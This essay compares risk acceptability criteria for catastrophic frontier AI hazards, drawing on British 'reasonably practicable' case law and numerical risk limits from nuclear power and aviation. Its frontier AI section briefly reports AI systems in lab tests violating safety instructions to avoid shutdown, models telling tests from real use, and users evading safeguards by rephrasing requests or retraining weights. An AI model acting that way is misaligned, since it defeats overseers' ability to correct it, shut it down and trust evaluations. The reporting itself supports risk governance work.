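# Which risk acceptability criterion should govern catastrophic hazards from frontier AI

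## Three criteria for when a risk is low enough

A risk acceptability criterion is a rule for deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after precautions. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and medical device manufacturers all work under one, because precautions rarely eliminate the chance of harm and somebody has to decide when to stop adding them. The main candidates for AI are to cut risk as far as possible, to cut it as low as is reasonably practicable, or to keep it below a fixed number. Companies that build frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable in existence) must decide whether to accept the remaining risk at every release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company deploying a model necessarily accepts some risk. When they wrote, companies did not appear to have clear limits on how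 much.

### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is the likelihood that it will, together with a measure of how bad the harm would be. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. The risk from the water depends on things like how many people use the stairs and how far they would fall. A probability such as "one in a thousand" does not describe a risk unless the harm is also specified.

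Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen precautions are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any mitigation. Suppose a model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and its developer trains it to refuse, filters its answers and watches for suspicious accounts. The acceptability criterion applies to the risk that remains after these measures.

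Risk to one person and risk to a whole society need separate measures. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular exposed person dies. Societal risk is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Suppose two factories each have 1,000 neighbours, and each neighbour has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by the factory. The first factory has leaks that kill one person at a time, while the only possible accident at the second is an explosion that would kill all 1,000. Both have the same individual risk and the same average toll of 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01 deaths a year. But the frequency of accidents that kill at least 100 people is zero at the first factory and 1 in 100,000 per year at the second.

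The catastrophes that worry people about frontier AI are much more like the explosion. A 1 in a million yearly chance of an event that kills everyone gives each person an individual risk of 1 in a million, which would count as a minor risk at work. Regulators have other reasons to consider how many people an accident could kill. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) links accidents with many deaths to a loss of public trust in the operator, the regulator and the government, even if the accident had seemed very unlikely beforehand.

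### The three criteria

Under "as far as possible" (AFAP), the operator must reduce risk until no further reduction is possible. On the strict reading, the operator can't reject a possible reduction because of its cost. The phrase has long been used in European medical device law, where lawyers and manufacturers dispute whether cost or lost benefit may limit what counts as possible.

The British criterion, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires the operator to take a precaution unless the sacrifice is out of proportion to the risk the precaution removes. Since a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, the usual reading has been the gross disproportion test, under which the operator may refuse only if the cost greatly exceeds the safety benefit. The disproportion factor is how many times greater than the benefit the cost must be. In HSE's examples of the extremes, £1 million is obviously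 too much to spend to spare five staff bruised knees but obviously not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

A numerical limit is a fixed maximum probability or frequency of a stated harm. American aviation guidance, for example, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. The operator may not proceed while the risk is above the limit, whatever the cost of complying, but may stop adding precautions once the risk is below it.

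The three criteria can give different answers about the same staircase. Suppose that 100 people use it and each has a 2 in a million chance per year of dying in a fall. A non-slip surface would halve that chance and last 20 years, so it would prevent 100 × 0.000001 × 20 = 0.002 deaths. If the owner values preventing a death at £2 million (an invented figure), the benefit is £4,000. Suppose also that the numerical limit is 1 in 100,000 per person per year.

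If the surface costs £6,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. The owner must still fit it under AFAP, and very likely under ALARP too, since a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The numerical limit does not require the surface, because the risk is already a fifth of the limit. If the surface costs £400,000, a hundred times the benefit, the owner can refuse under ALARP, and only strict AFAP still requires it.

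The limit can also be stricter than ALARP. If the risk had started at 1 in 10,000, the surface would reduce it to 1 in 20,000, which is still five times the limit, and the owner would have to close the stairs. ALARP would let them stay open if closing them were a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. If AFAP is read as setting no limit on the sacrifice required, it would rule out any staircase on which someone might fall, because closing the stairs is always possible.

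Regulators can also combine the criteria. HSE treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below that ceiling, it expects operators to keep reducing risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It calls the risks that remain "tolerable", which it distinguishes from "acceptable". People put up with a tolerable risk to secure some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly, and not everyone would agree to have it imposed on them.

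### What an operator needs in order to apply them

The main input to AFAP is a list of possible measures. An AI developer's list might include removing dangerous material from the training data, monitoring and vetting users, and not releasing the model. It is hard to decide where the list should end. HSE tells its staff that ALARP does not oblige anyone to take every conceivable measure, "however theoretical". AFAP, as worded, has no such exclusion.

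ALARP requires more information. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance on major industrial hazards, calls for the sacrifice that each further measure involves, the harm it would avert, and a comparison of the two that takes account of the baseline risk. A larger baseline risk justifies a larger disproportion between the sacrifice and the harm averted. The operator has to subtract its own gains, such as cheaper plant replacement, from the cost. In most workplaces nobody does this calculation. Inspectors instead compare the precautions in place with good practice, which HSE settles by consensus with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. If a new technology has no good practice to compare with, the operator has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice directly, from first principles.

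Under a numerical limit, costs are not considered, and whether a risk is acceptable depends only on an estimate of how likely the stated harm is with the precautions in place. That estimate can come from historical data, models or expert judgment. Koessler and colleagues regard the risks of AI as extremely hard to estimate, and they add that a limit may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

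The operator has to show that it has met whichever criterion applies. In many industries it does so with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case can serve any of the criteria. Under AFAP, the operator would argue that it has taken every possible measure. Under ALARP, it would argue that the measures it turned down would have cost grossly more than they were worth. Under a numerical limit, it would argue that the estimated risk is below the limit.

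### The hazards of frontier AI

One hazard is that AI models could help people build biological or chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back. By June 2026 the concern extended to people with more skill and money. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It placed the model below its own threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

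Large cyberattacks are another catastrophic hazard. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cyber capability level it labels "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use and released the model, in effect judging the remaining risk acceptable.

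Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause it. Later assessments give more cause for concern. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, found that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

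When the United Nations panel published its report, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow (United Nations, 2026). None of the three criteria requires such a guarantee, unless AFAP means giving up the activity. HSE says plainly that accidents will sometimes happen even where the risk is ALARP.

### Why these hazards strain every criterion

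HSE can calculate from recorded deaths that the yearly risk of a fatal accident at work in Britain is under 1 in 100,000. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the conditions that could trigger them as "insufficiently understood", and much of the evidence on future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

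The absence of past catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the record rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only yearly rates above roughly 3/*n*. Four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 therefore rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year from the record alone would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. This lack of evidence is most serious for the numerical limit, but an ALARP comparison also requires an estimate of how much risk a safeguard removes, and under AFAP someone still has to distinguish measures that work from those that only look careful.

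Unlike a handrail, an AI safeguard also faces users who want it to fail and adapt to get around it. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), others can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. The risk reduction measured before release may therefore not last. The measurement may also be inaccurate, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

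The technology also changes faster than regulators usually work. The United Nations panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, or grew roughly threefold to eightfold in a year. A risk estimate for one model may be of little use for judging its successor. Good practice under ALARP depends on a consensus that forms slowly, and this pace leaves little time for it. The list of possible measures under AFAP also keeps changing.

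Finally, most people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. HSE observed that people will take high risks by choice but are far less tolerant of risks that others impose on them and that they have little control over. Someone who dies in an engineered epidemic may never have used an AI model. The United Nations panel finds the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to absorb the damage. The panel also counts 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. A developer that weighs costs against risk reductions is largely weighing its own costs against other people's lives. Even a perfect estimate of the costs and risks would not settle whether the developer may make that decision for them.

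For now, developers mostly decide when a risk is low enough. They set their own thresholds, usually in terms of what a model can do, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. Which criterion should govern that decision when the harm is very unlikely but very severe, and nobody can estimate its probability with much confidence?

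## How British courts defined "reasonably practicable", 1949 to 2011

British statutes word the ALARP duty as "so far as is reasonably practicable" but don't define the phrase. Since the 1940s, judges have worked out what it requires by deciding, usually after a death or an injury, whether an employer had done enough. The fullest review of their decisions is in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), a dispute about noisy knitting machines. In that case, a senior judge also doubted whether the gross disproportion test belongs in the law.

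### The two scales

The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A timberman, a miner who fits the supports in underground roads, had died when a hidden defect caused part of the side of a roadway to fall. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the owner had to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to a summary of the case by the legal advice organisation CASCAIDr, the owner could avoid paying damages only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach.

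Lord Justice Asquith read "reasonably practicable" as narrower than "physically possible". He said the owner had to weigh "the quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner had a defence if he could show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

The Coal Board lost because it had made no such comparison. Its officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads had artificial supports. So the result did not depend on how large the disproportion had to be.

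Asquith's words are also narrower than the test that grew out of them. He said that a gross disproportion excuses the owner, but he did not say that only a gross disproportion does. It is therefore unclear whether the owner of the staircase may refuse the £6,000 surface, which costs more than its benefit is worth, but not grossly more. HSE is explicit in its guidance on major hazards, where it tells staff that the disproportion "must always be gross", though it does not define "gross".

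Lord Justice Tucker added in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. Regulators later turned this idea into disproportion factors that rise with the risk.

### A fault that nobody could detect

Five years later, a case about another rock fall reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954). A mine roof had fallen and killed an employee because of "slickenside", an unusual geological condition that no known method could detect beforehand. The mine owner tested its roofs by tapping them but did not prop them. The claimant argued that the owner could have propped every roof, and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable". If the Lords had agreed, the British criterion would have been close to AFAP.

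Lord Reid held that an employer must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". In this case, the danger was very rare. Propping would have been expensive and troublesome, though not prohibitively so. It would have come nowhere near complete protection and would have given the miners a false sense of security. Together, these facts excused the owner from propping.

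Asquith's comparison of risk and sacrifice covers only some of those considerations. A false sense of security, for example, is neither a sacrifice by the owner nor part of the risk from the rock. Lord Reid did not try to express the balance as a ratio. Lord Keith went further. He thought there was "no general rule or test" that courts could safely rely on, and he was not prepared to decide an employer's liability solely by the proportion between risk and sacrifice.

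The Lords also settled when the assessment takes place. Lord Oaksey agreed with a judge in the court below that the owner had to do only what seemed necessary on the best assessment available immediately before the accident. Lord Tucker said that a "secure" roof had to be secure against all the known geological hazards of mining, but not against an earthquake or an atom bomb.

Hidden defects caused both deaths, but the Coal Board lost and the Gotham company won. This was largely because there were good reasons to leave the Gotham roofs without props, while the Coal Board's officials had never considered whether to add supports.

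### Who has to prove it

In most safety disputes, the employer knows far more than the injured person about what could have been done, so it matters who has to produce the evidence. The House of Lords decided this point in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons Ltd* (1967, usually cited as 1968). Alexander Nimmo was unloading railway wagons at a Scottish factory and was injured when the bale under him tipped up. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to make every workplace safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Nimmo's lawyers deliberately did not allege that his employers could reasonably have made the wagon safe, because they wanted a ruling that he did not have to allege it.

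Lord Reid explained that if Nimmo bore the burden of proof, Nimmo would have to propose a particular method of making the place safe and support it with evidence, whereas if the employers bore it, he could wait for their evidence and cross-examine their witnesses. The Scottish courts had sided with the employers, who had a sympathetic case because they had no control over how the wagons were loaded.

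A majority of the Lords put the burden of proof on the employers. Lord Guest could not believe that Parliament had meant to demand as little of them as the common law of negligence, under which the injured person must prove that the employer failed to take reasonable steps. The majority also considered which side could prove the point more easily.

Parliament used the same qualification in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health and safety of their employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards others whom the business might put at risk, such as neighbours and passers-by. Breaking either duty is a crime. Stewart (2007) observes in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish solicitors, that employers prosecuted under section 2 hardly ever succeed with the defence that they did all that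 was reasonably practicable.

### The European challenge

The European Commission nevertheless thought that the British wording demanded too little. A 1989 European directive made employers responsible for their workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Member states could relieve employers of responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, and for exceptional events whose consequences no amount of due care would have avoided. Neither exception mentions cost. In 2005 the Commission asked the European Court of Justice to declare that section 2 of the 1974 Act fell short of the directive.

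According to Stewart, the Commission assumed that the directive made employers liable whenever preventive measures failed and a worker came to harm, unless an outside event was to blame. The UK disputed that assumption, and the Court agreed with the UK. It held that the directive requires employers to take the preventive measures specified in its other articles, but does not make them liable for every injury. The Commission had therefore not shown that the British qualification breached the directive. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) adds that the Court found the Commission's argument not clear enough and short of evidence. On 14 June 2007 the Court dismissed the case and ordered the Commission to pay the UK's costs.

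HSE announced the same day, in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), that the Court had upheld a key element of British law. This reading was generous, because the Court had rejected the Commission's case without establishing that employers may weigh cost against safety.

Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court on the case, recommended dismissing the Commission's claim. But McDonald reports that Mengozzi also considered any defence going beyond technical infeasibility to be contrary to the directive's purpose, which would rule out a defence based on cost. That is very nearly the strict reading of AFAP. An Advocate General's opinion is not binding, so the question of cost stayed open in European law, and the Commission later objected to ALARP again in its rules for medical devices.

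According to Stewart, Ireland had already reached a compromise by keeping the phrase "reasonably practicable" but redefining it in a 2005 Act to match the directive's exceptions, which apparently satisfied the Commission. Britain and Ireland could therefore use the same words for noticeably different duties.

The UK also defended its wording by pointing to its safety record. In 2003 Great Britain had 1.1 deaths at work per 100,000 workers, against a European average of 2.5. HSE itself advised some care with such comparisons. The figures cannot show that the wording caused the difference, but at most that a country can let employers consider cost and still have few fatal accidents. They cover accidents involving falls, vehicles and machinery, which are frequent enough to count, so they provide little evidence of how the same wording would perform against a rare catastrophe.

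### Which risks count

The question of what is reasonably practicable arises only if there is a risk. The House of Lords considered what counts as a risk in *R v Chargot* (2008), a prosecution that followed the death of a man whose dumper truck had overturned. The main dispute was whether prosecutors had to prove exactly what the employer had done wrong. Lord Hope, with the agreement of the other judges, held that they did not. Sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 prescribe a result, and an employer who has not achieved it must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

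A duty this broad could have made employers responsible for every imaginable danger, so Lord Hope limited it to "material" risks, which any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. He excluded "trivial or fanciful" risks and said that the law does not aim at an environment entirely free of risk.

A very unlikely disaster does not fit easily into this scheme. It is not trivial, and whether it is fanciful depends on what people know about how it might happen. Lady Justice Smith gave part of an answer in the Court of Appeal in *Baker*. According to a summary of her judgment by Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, the quantum of risk covers the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. On that view, an employer cannot dismiss a danger that could kill many people merely because it is improbable. But the Supreme Court overturned her decision on other grounds, and her reasoning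 does not indicate how far a given severity should make up for low likelihood.

### Safe by the standards of the time

The claimants in *Baker* had worked in knitting factories in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. A 1972 government code of practice set a noise limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, but warned that this would not remove all risk of hearing loss, because some people are much more sensitive to noise than others. Mrs Baker worked for 18 years in noise of about 85 or 86 decibels, which has roughly 40 per cent of the sound energy of 90, and lost some of her hearing. The trial judge would have awarded her £5,000, but he found that her employer had met the standards of the day.

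The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Smith held that a workplace is either safe or not, and that what is objectively safe cannot change with time. The factory was unsafe because some workers were bound to suffer hearing damage at 85 decibels. The employer therefore had to show that it could not reasonably have provided ear protectors, and it failed to do so.

The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, held that courts must judge safety by "the general knowledge and standards of the times". Otherwise they would punish employers for missing standards that did not yet exist. Because the official code treated levels below 90 decibels as acceptable, an ordinary employer could rely on it through most of the 1980s.

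The owners of Meridian and the managers of Pretty Polly had looked into the risks of noise below 90 decibels for themselves, and by early 1983 they understood that it would damage some workers' hearing. The noise in their factories was no more harmful than elsewhere, but the Court held both companies in breach of their duty from the beginning of 1985, about five years earlier than employers with ordinary knowledge, because they had known of the risk sooner.

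Lord Kerr dissented. In his view, a place could be unsafe even if the employer had good reason to believe it was safe. What the employer knew at the time mattered only at the next stage, when the court asked whether precautions were reasonably practicable. He also thought that these employers had known enough. They had learned from the code that some workers were at risk, and from 1976 they could use a British Standard to estimate how many. Ear protectors were cheap, and nobody challenged the trial judge's finding that cost was no excuse for not offering them.

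Kerr particularly criticised the consultants who had advised the industry. One of them admitted that he had advised employers on how to comply with the law and the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm. Lord Clarke agreed with Kerr's analysis and would also have found the employers liable.

The dissent is somewhat persuasive on the facts, because the precaution was cheap and the harm permanent. But the majority's approach is easier for employers to follow, because they can consult current knowledge but not what a court will know twenty years later. It also gives them an incentive to avoid learning about risks, since Meridian and Pretty Polly were liable because they had learned more than other employers. The law partly offsets this incentive by requiring every employer to keep reasonably up to date.

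### Whether the disproportion must be gross

Smith had also said that an employer must show "at least a substantial disproportion" between the burden of a precaution and the risk. In paragraph 84 of his judgment, Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". He pointed out that the statute requires an employer only to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. On his reading, the statute gives safety no extra weight when the risk is compared with the burden.

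The remark was *obiter*, meaning that the judge did not need it to decide the case and that it does not bind later courts. Lord Mance had already found that the factories were safe by the standards of the time, and he said that the question of practicability did "not strictly arise". The other judges in the majority did not clearly join him. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but did not mention it, and he accepted Smith's description of *Edwards* as the classic exposition of the phrase. Lord Saville briefly agreed with Lord Mance and Lord Dyson but did not discuss the gross disproportion test. Lord Kerr expressly endorsed the test, and Lord Clarke relied on Lord Kerr's reasoning. One of the five judges had therefore plainly rejected the test, and two supported it.

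Lord Mance's argument is stronger than the number of judges who backed it suggests. The word "grossly" does not appear in the statute. Smith took the requirement from comments in two cases older than *Marshall*, and in *Marshall* a higher court asked only what was unreasonable "in the whole circumstances". But Parliament reused "reasonably practicable" in 1974, 25 years after *Edwards*, without giving it a new meaning. Weighting the test towards safety also makes practical sense, because an employer usually knows the cost of a precaution much better than the size of the risk, and has a reason to underestimate it.

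Commentators drew different lessons from *Baker*. *Factory fit*, in Solicitors Journal, concluded that an employer must still show a disproportion, but not a gross one. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, in the safety professionals' magazine SHP, reported that *Baker* was relevant to sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act, but mainly for its finding on foreseeability. The Court of Appeal had used *Baker* this way in 2011, when it heard appeals by two convicted companies, Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia. HSE's guidance on major hazards still uses the word "gross".

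The most serious attempt to act on Lord Mance's remark came from the nuclear industry. In November 2025 a government-appointed panel, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, recommended new legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) connects the recommendation directly to paragraph 84. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed to the Taskforce a test almost identical to the one it recommended, so the paper is an advocate's account of the law.

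Ministers accepted the principle of the recommendations, but their plan was less definite about abandoning the old test. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, still described the case law in terms of gross disproportion. It promised to define the term in legislation for nuclear employers while maintaining the level of protection, and aimed to do so by the end of 2026. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported at the end of September that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

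Gross disproportion remains the working test in Britain, based on a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment and decades of regulatory practice. The Supreme Court could drop it without contradicting anything that it or the House of Lords had to decide in these cases.

### A hazard with no accepted practice

If a British court applied this law to a company that had released a dangerous AI model, the company would have to prove that further safeguards were not reasonably practicable. If its staff had never compared the safeguards they left out with the risk these would have removed, the company would be in much the same position as the Coal Board.

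A frontier AI developer could hardly claim that the main hazards were unforeseeable. Anthropic and OpenAI have published assessments of the harm that Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra could help people do. A company that publishes such assessments looks more like Meridian or Pretty Polly than like the average knitting firm.

A flaw that no test could have revealed is a harder case. *Marshall* suggests that a developer need not take every general precaution against undetectable flaws, especially if the precaution is expensive, works poorly and makes people overconfident. Some AI safeguards plausibly have these faults. But the Gotham company was weighing props against a rare rockfall in its own mine. Lord Reid's "whole circumstances" would presumably include how many people could be killed, and a court might reach the opposite result if millions could die.

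Employers usually defend themselves by pointing to what others in their industry do. Mr Justice Swanwick gave the classic statement of when this defence works in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), which the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Baker*. An employer may follow a recognised practice that has caused no mishap over a substantial period, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably abreast of it, and one who knows more than average may have to do more than average. In a 1984 case about shipyard noise, Mr Justice Mustill said that courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow".

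Frontier AI developers have few settled practices of this kind to follow. Their safety policies are only a few years old, and they wrote the policies themselves. Lord Dyson noted in *Baker* that even an official code may fail to protect an employer, for example because interested parties lobbied heavily to lower its standards or because it has fallen behind the technology. Both dangers are obvious in AI. According to Wangmo, the nuclear regulator has also emphasised that "relevant good practice" is a regulatory concept, not one the law prescribes. A developer could therefore match all its competitors and still fail the legal test, though a court would take the comparison into account.

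The cases give less help with the benefits that people would lose if a developer held a model back. Asquith weighed the risk against the owner's money, time and trouble. None of these judges had to decide whether an employer could also count benefits to the rest of society, such as a medical discovery that a delay would postpone. The answer could decide the outcome for AI, where developers often justify a release by its benefits to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticises a similar restriction on nuclear regulators, who in individual decisions cannot take account of the carbon emissions that a new reactor would avoid. The government plans to let the nuclear regulator consider climate, national security and economic growth.

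The cases also do not set a level of risk at which an activity must stop. If every remaining precaution is grossly disproportionate, the employer has done all that the statute requires, however much risk is left. As the Taskforce notes, HSE's upper limit on tolerable risk comes from regulatory policy, not from the 1974 Act.

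## Numerical limits on the risk of death, 1967 to 2001

In 1967, the year the House of Lords decided *Nimmo*, a British nuclear engineer proposed an upper limit on risk, which the judges never did, and expressed it in numbers. Over the next few decades, regulators in several industries set limits on how often their industries' technologies could kill people. They based most of these limits on risks that people already seemed to tolerate.

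### Farmer's line

The designers of the first nuclear power stations could not calculate how likely a plant was to fail. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), they made every part very robust and added several layers of protection where they saw a chance of failure. F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, wanted to know how often each possible accident would happen and how much radioactivity it would release.

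As Griesmeyer and Okrent recount in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981), Farmer drew a line on a graph of accident frequency against the size of the release of iodine-131, one of the most harmful substances that escape in a reactor accident. An accident was acceptable if it fell below the line. He also proposed an overall target of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year.

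On Farmer's line, an accident with ten times the release had to be about 32 times rarer (10 to the power 1.5). The line therefore allowed a smaller contribution to the average yearly release from large accidents than from small ones. Later British papers gave the line a slope of one, so a release ten times larger had to be only ten times rarer.

In *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, a letter to a nuclear journal, the American engineer David Okrent (1975) pointed out a flaw in the line. A reactor can fail in many ways, and each may fall below the line even when their total risk is much higher than the line suggests. If the limit for a certain release is 1 in 100,000 a year, a reactor with 100 different faults, each just under the limit, would have almost a 1 in 1,000 chance of that release each year. Farmer had assumed that only a few accidents would come near the line.

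British nuclear inspectors later allowed for this by setting a stricter limit for each sequence of faults than for the total. They wanted accidents that could give the most exposed person a very large radiation dose to happen no more than once in a million reactor-years, so far as was reasonably practicable. Their working rule was that no single sequence should have more than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing such an accident.

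### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Aircraft regulators based their target on the accident record, according to *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*. In the 1970s there were roughly four aircraft accidents per million hours of operation worldwide. If aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of them, that was four accidents per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted to improve on this, so they set a target of less than one per 10 million hours for all systems together.

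They also assumed that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the same step. Dividing the target by 100 gives each condition a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

Another common account starts from one serious accident per million hours instead of four and gives the same limit. The 10 per cent and the 100 are round numbers, so the limit is partly a convention, but it is based on an actual accident rate.

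The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, supplemented the numerical limit with design principles in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988). It told manufacturers to design aircraft so that no single failure would prevent a safe landing, and advised them to combine several principles because one is seldom adequate. If one broken part would cause a crash, a manufacturer therefore could not defend the design by calculating that the part would almost never break.

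### How to calculate a rare failure

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can show by test flights that it meets the limit. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components, which are high enough to measure. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If an accident requires two independent failures, they multiply the probabilities. If either failure alone would cause it, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small.

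HSE gives a simplified example from a nuclear plant. The main pumps that supply water to the boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 times it is needed. The chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 million per year.

Even if the reactor shuts down, its core stays hot and needs emergency cooling. Suppose there are two emergency pumps, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times, and that both run on a power supply that fails once in every 10,000 times. (These three figures are invented.) The tree then looks like this:

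```
Reactor overheats: about 1.1 in a million per year
  Main water supply fails: 1 in 100 per year
  AND either
    Shutdown fails: 1 in 100,000
    OR
    Emergency cooling fails: about 1 in 10,000
      Shared power supply fails: 1 in 10,000
      OR
      Pump A fails (1 in 1,000) AND pump B fails (1 in 1,000)
```

The two pumps would both fail by chance only once in a million times, but their shared power supply makes emergency cooling about 100 times less reliable than that. Engineers call this kind of weakness a common-mode failure. An engineer who forgot the power supply would calculate a chance of overheating about ten times too low, and nothing in the arithmetic would show the mistake. If one pump ran on steam instead, the chance of overheating would fall to about 1.1 in 10 million per year.

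### The American safety goals

A calculated probability is of little use to a regulator without a standard to compare it with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its standard on the other risks of everyday life. The first version of the policy dates from 1983 and the final one, after an evaluation, from 1986, according to an NRC history.

The NRC set two numerical goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The NRC put the yearly risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal is about 5 in 10 million a year.

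The goals were meant to keep a reactor from adding significantly to the risks its neighbours already faced. This is easy to explain to the public, but both goals concern the average risk to people living nearby, and neither limits how often an accident may kill a very large number of people at once. The goals were not a regulation, though the NRC drew on them for its guidelines on when to require changes to existing plants.

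### Three regions and where their boundaries came from

Britain's scheme came out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people did not have enough information to form an opinion. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 and revised them after a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a station at Hinkley Point.

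HSE divided risks into three regions: intolerable at the top, tolerable in the middle, where the ALARP duty applies, and "broadly acceptable" at the bottom, meaning too small to worry about as long as precautions are maintained. For individual risk, HSE used these figures:

| Risk of death per year | Use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for workers | The most that substantial groups of workers ordinarily accept, such as coalface miners |
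| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for the public | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | What Barnes had required at Hinkley Point |
| 1 in 1 million | Upper boundary of the broadly acceptable region | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

HSE had a fairly good reason for the workers' limit. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced higher risks. Workers also know something about the dangers of their jobs and have some choice about taking them. The public's limit is lower because people living near a plant have no such choice, but HSE did not explain why it should be exactly ten times lower. It remarked that this limit was, "as it happens", equal to the risk of death on the roads.

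Barnes had also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to make this a regulatory standard because the average depends on who is included. An operator could lower the average without making anyone safer, by counting more people who are rarely exposed to radiation. AI developers could do something similar if a limit applied to the average risk per user or per conversation.

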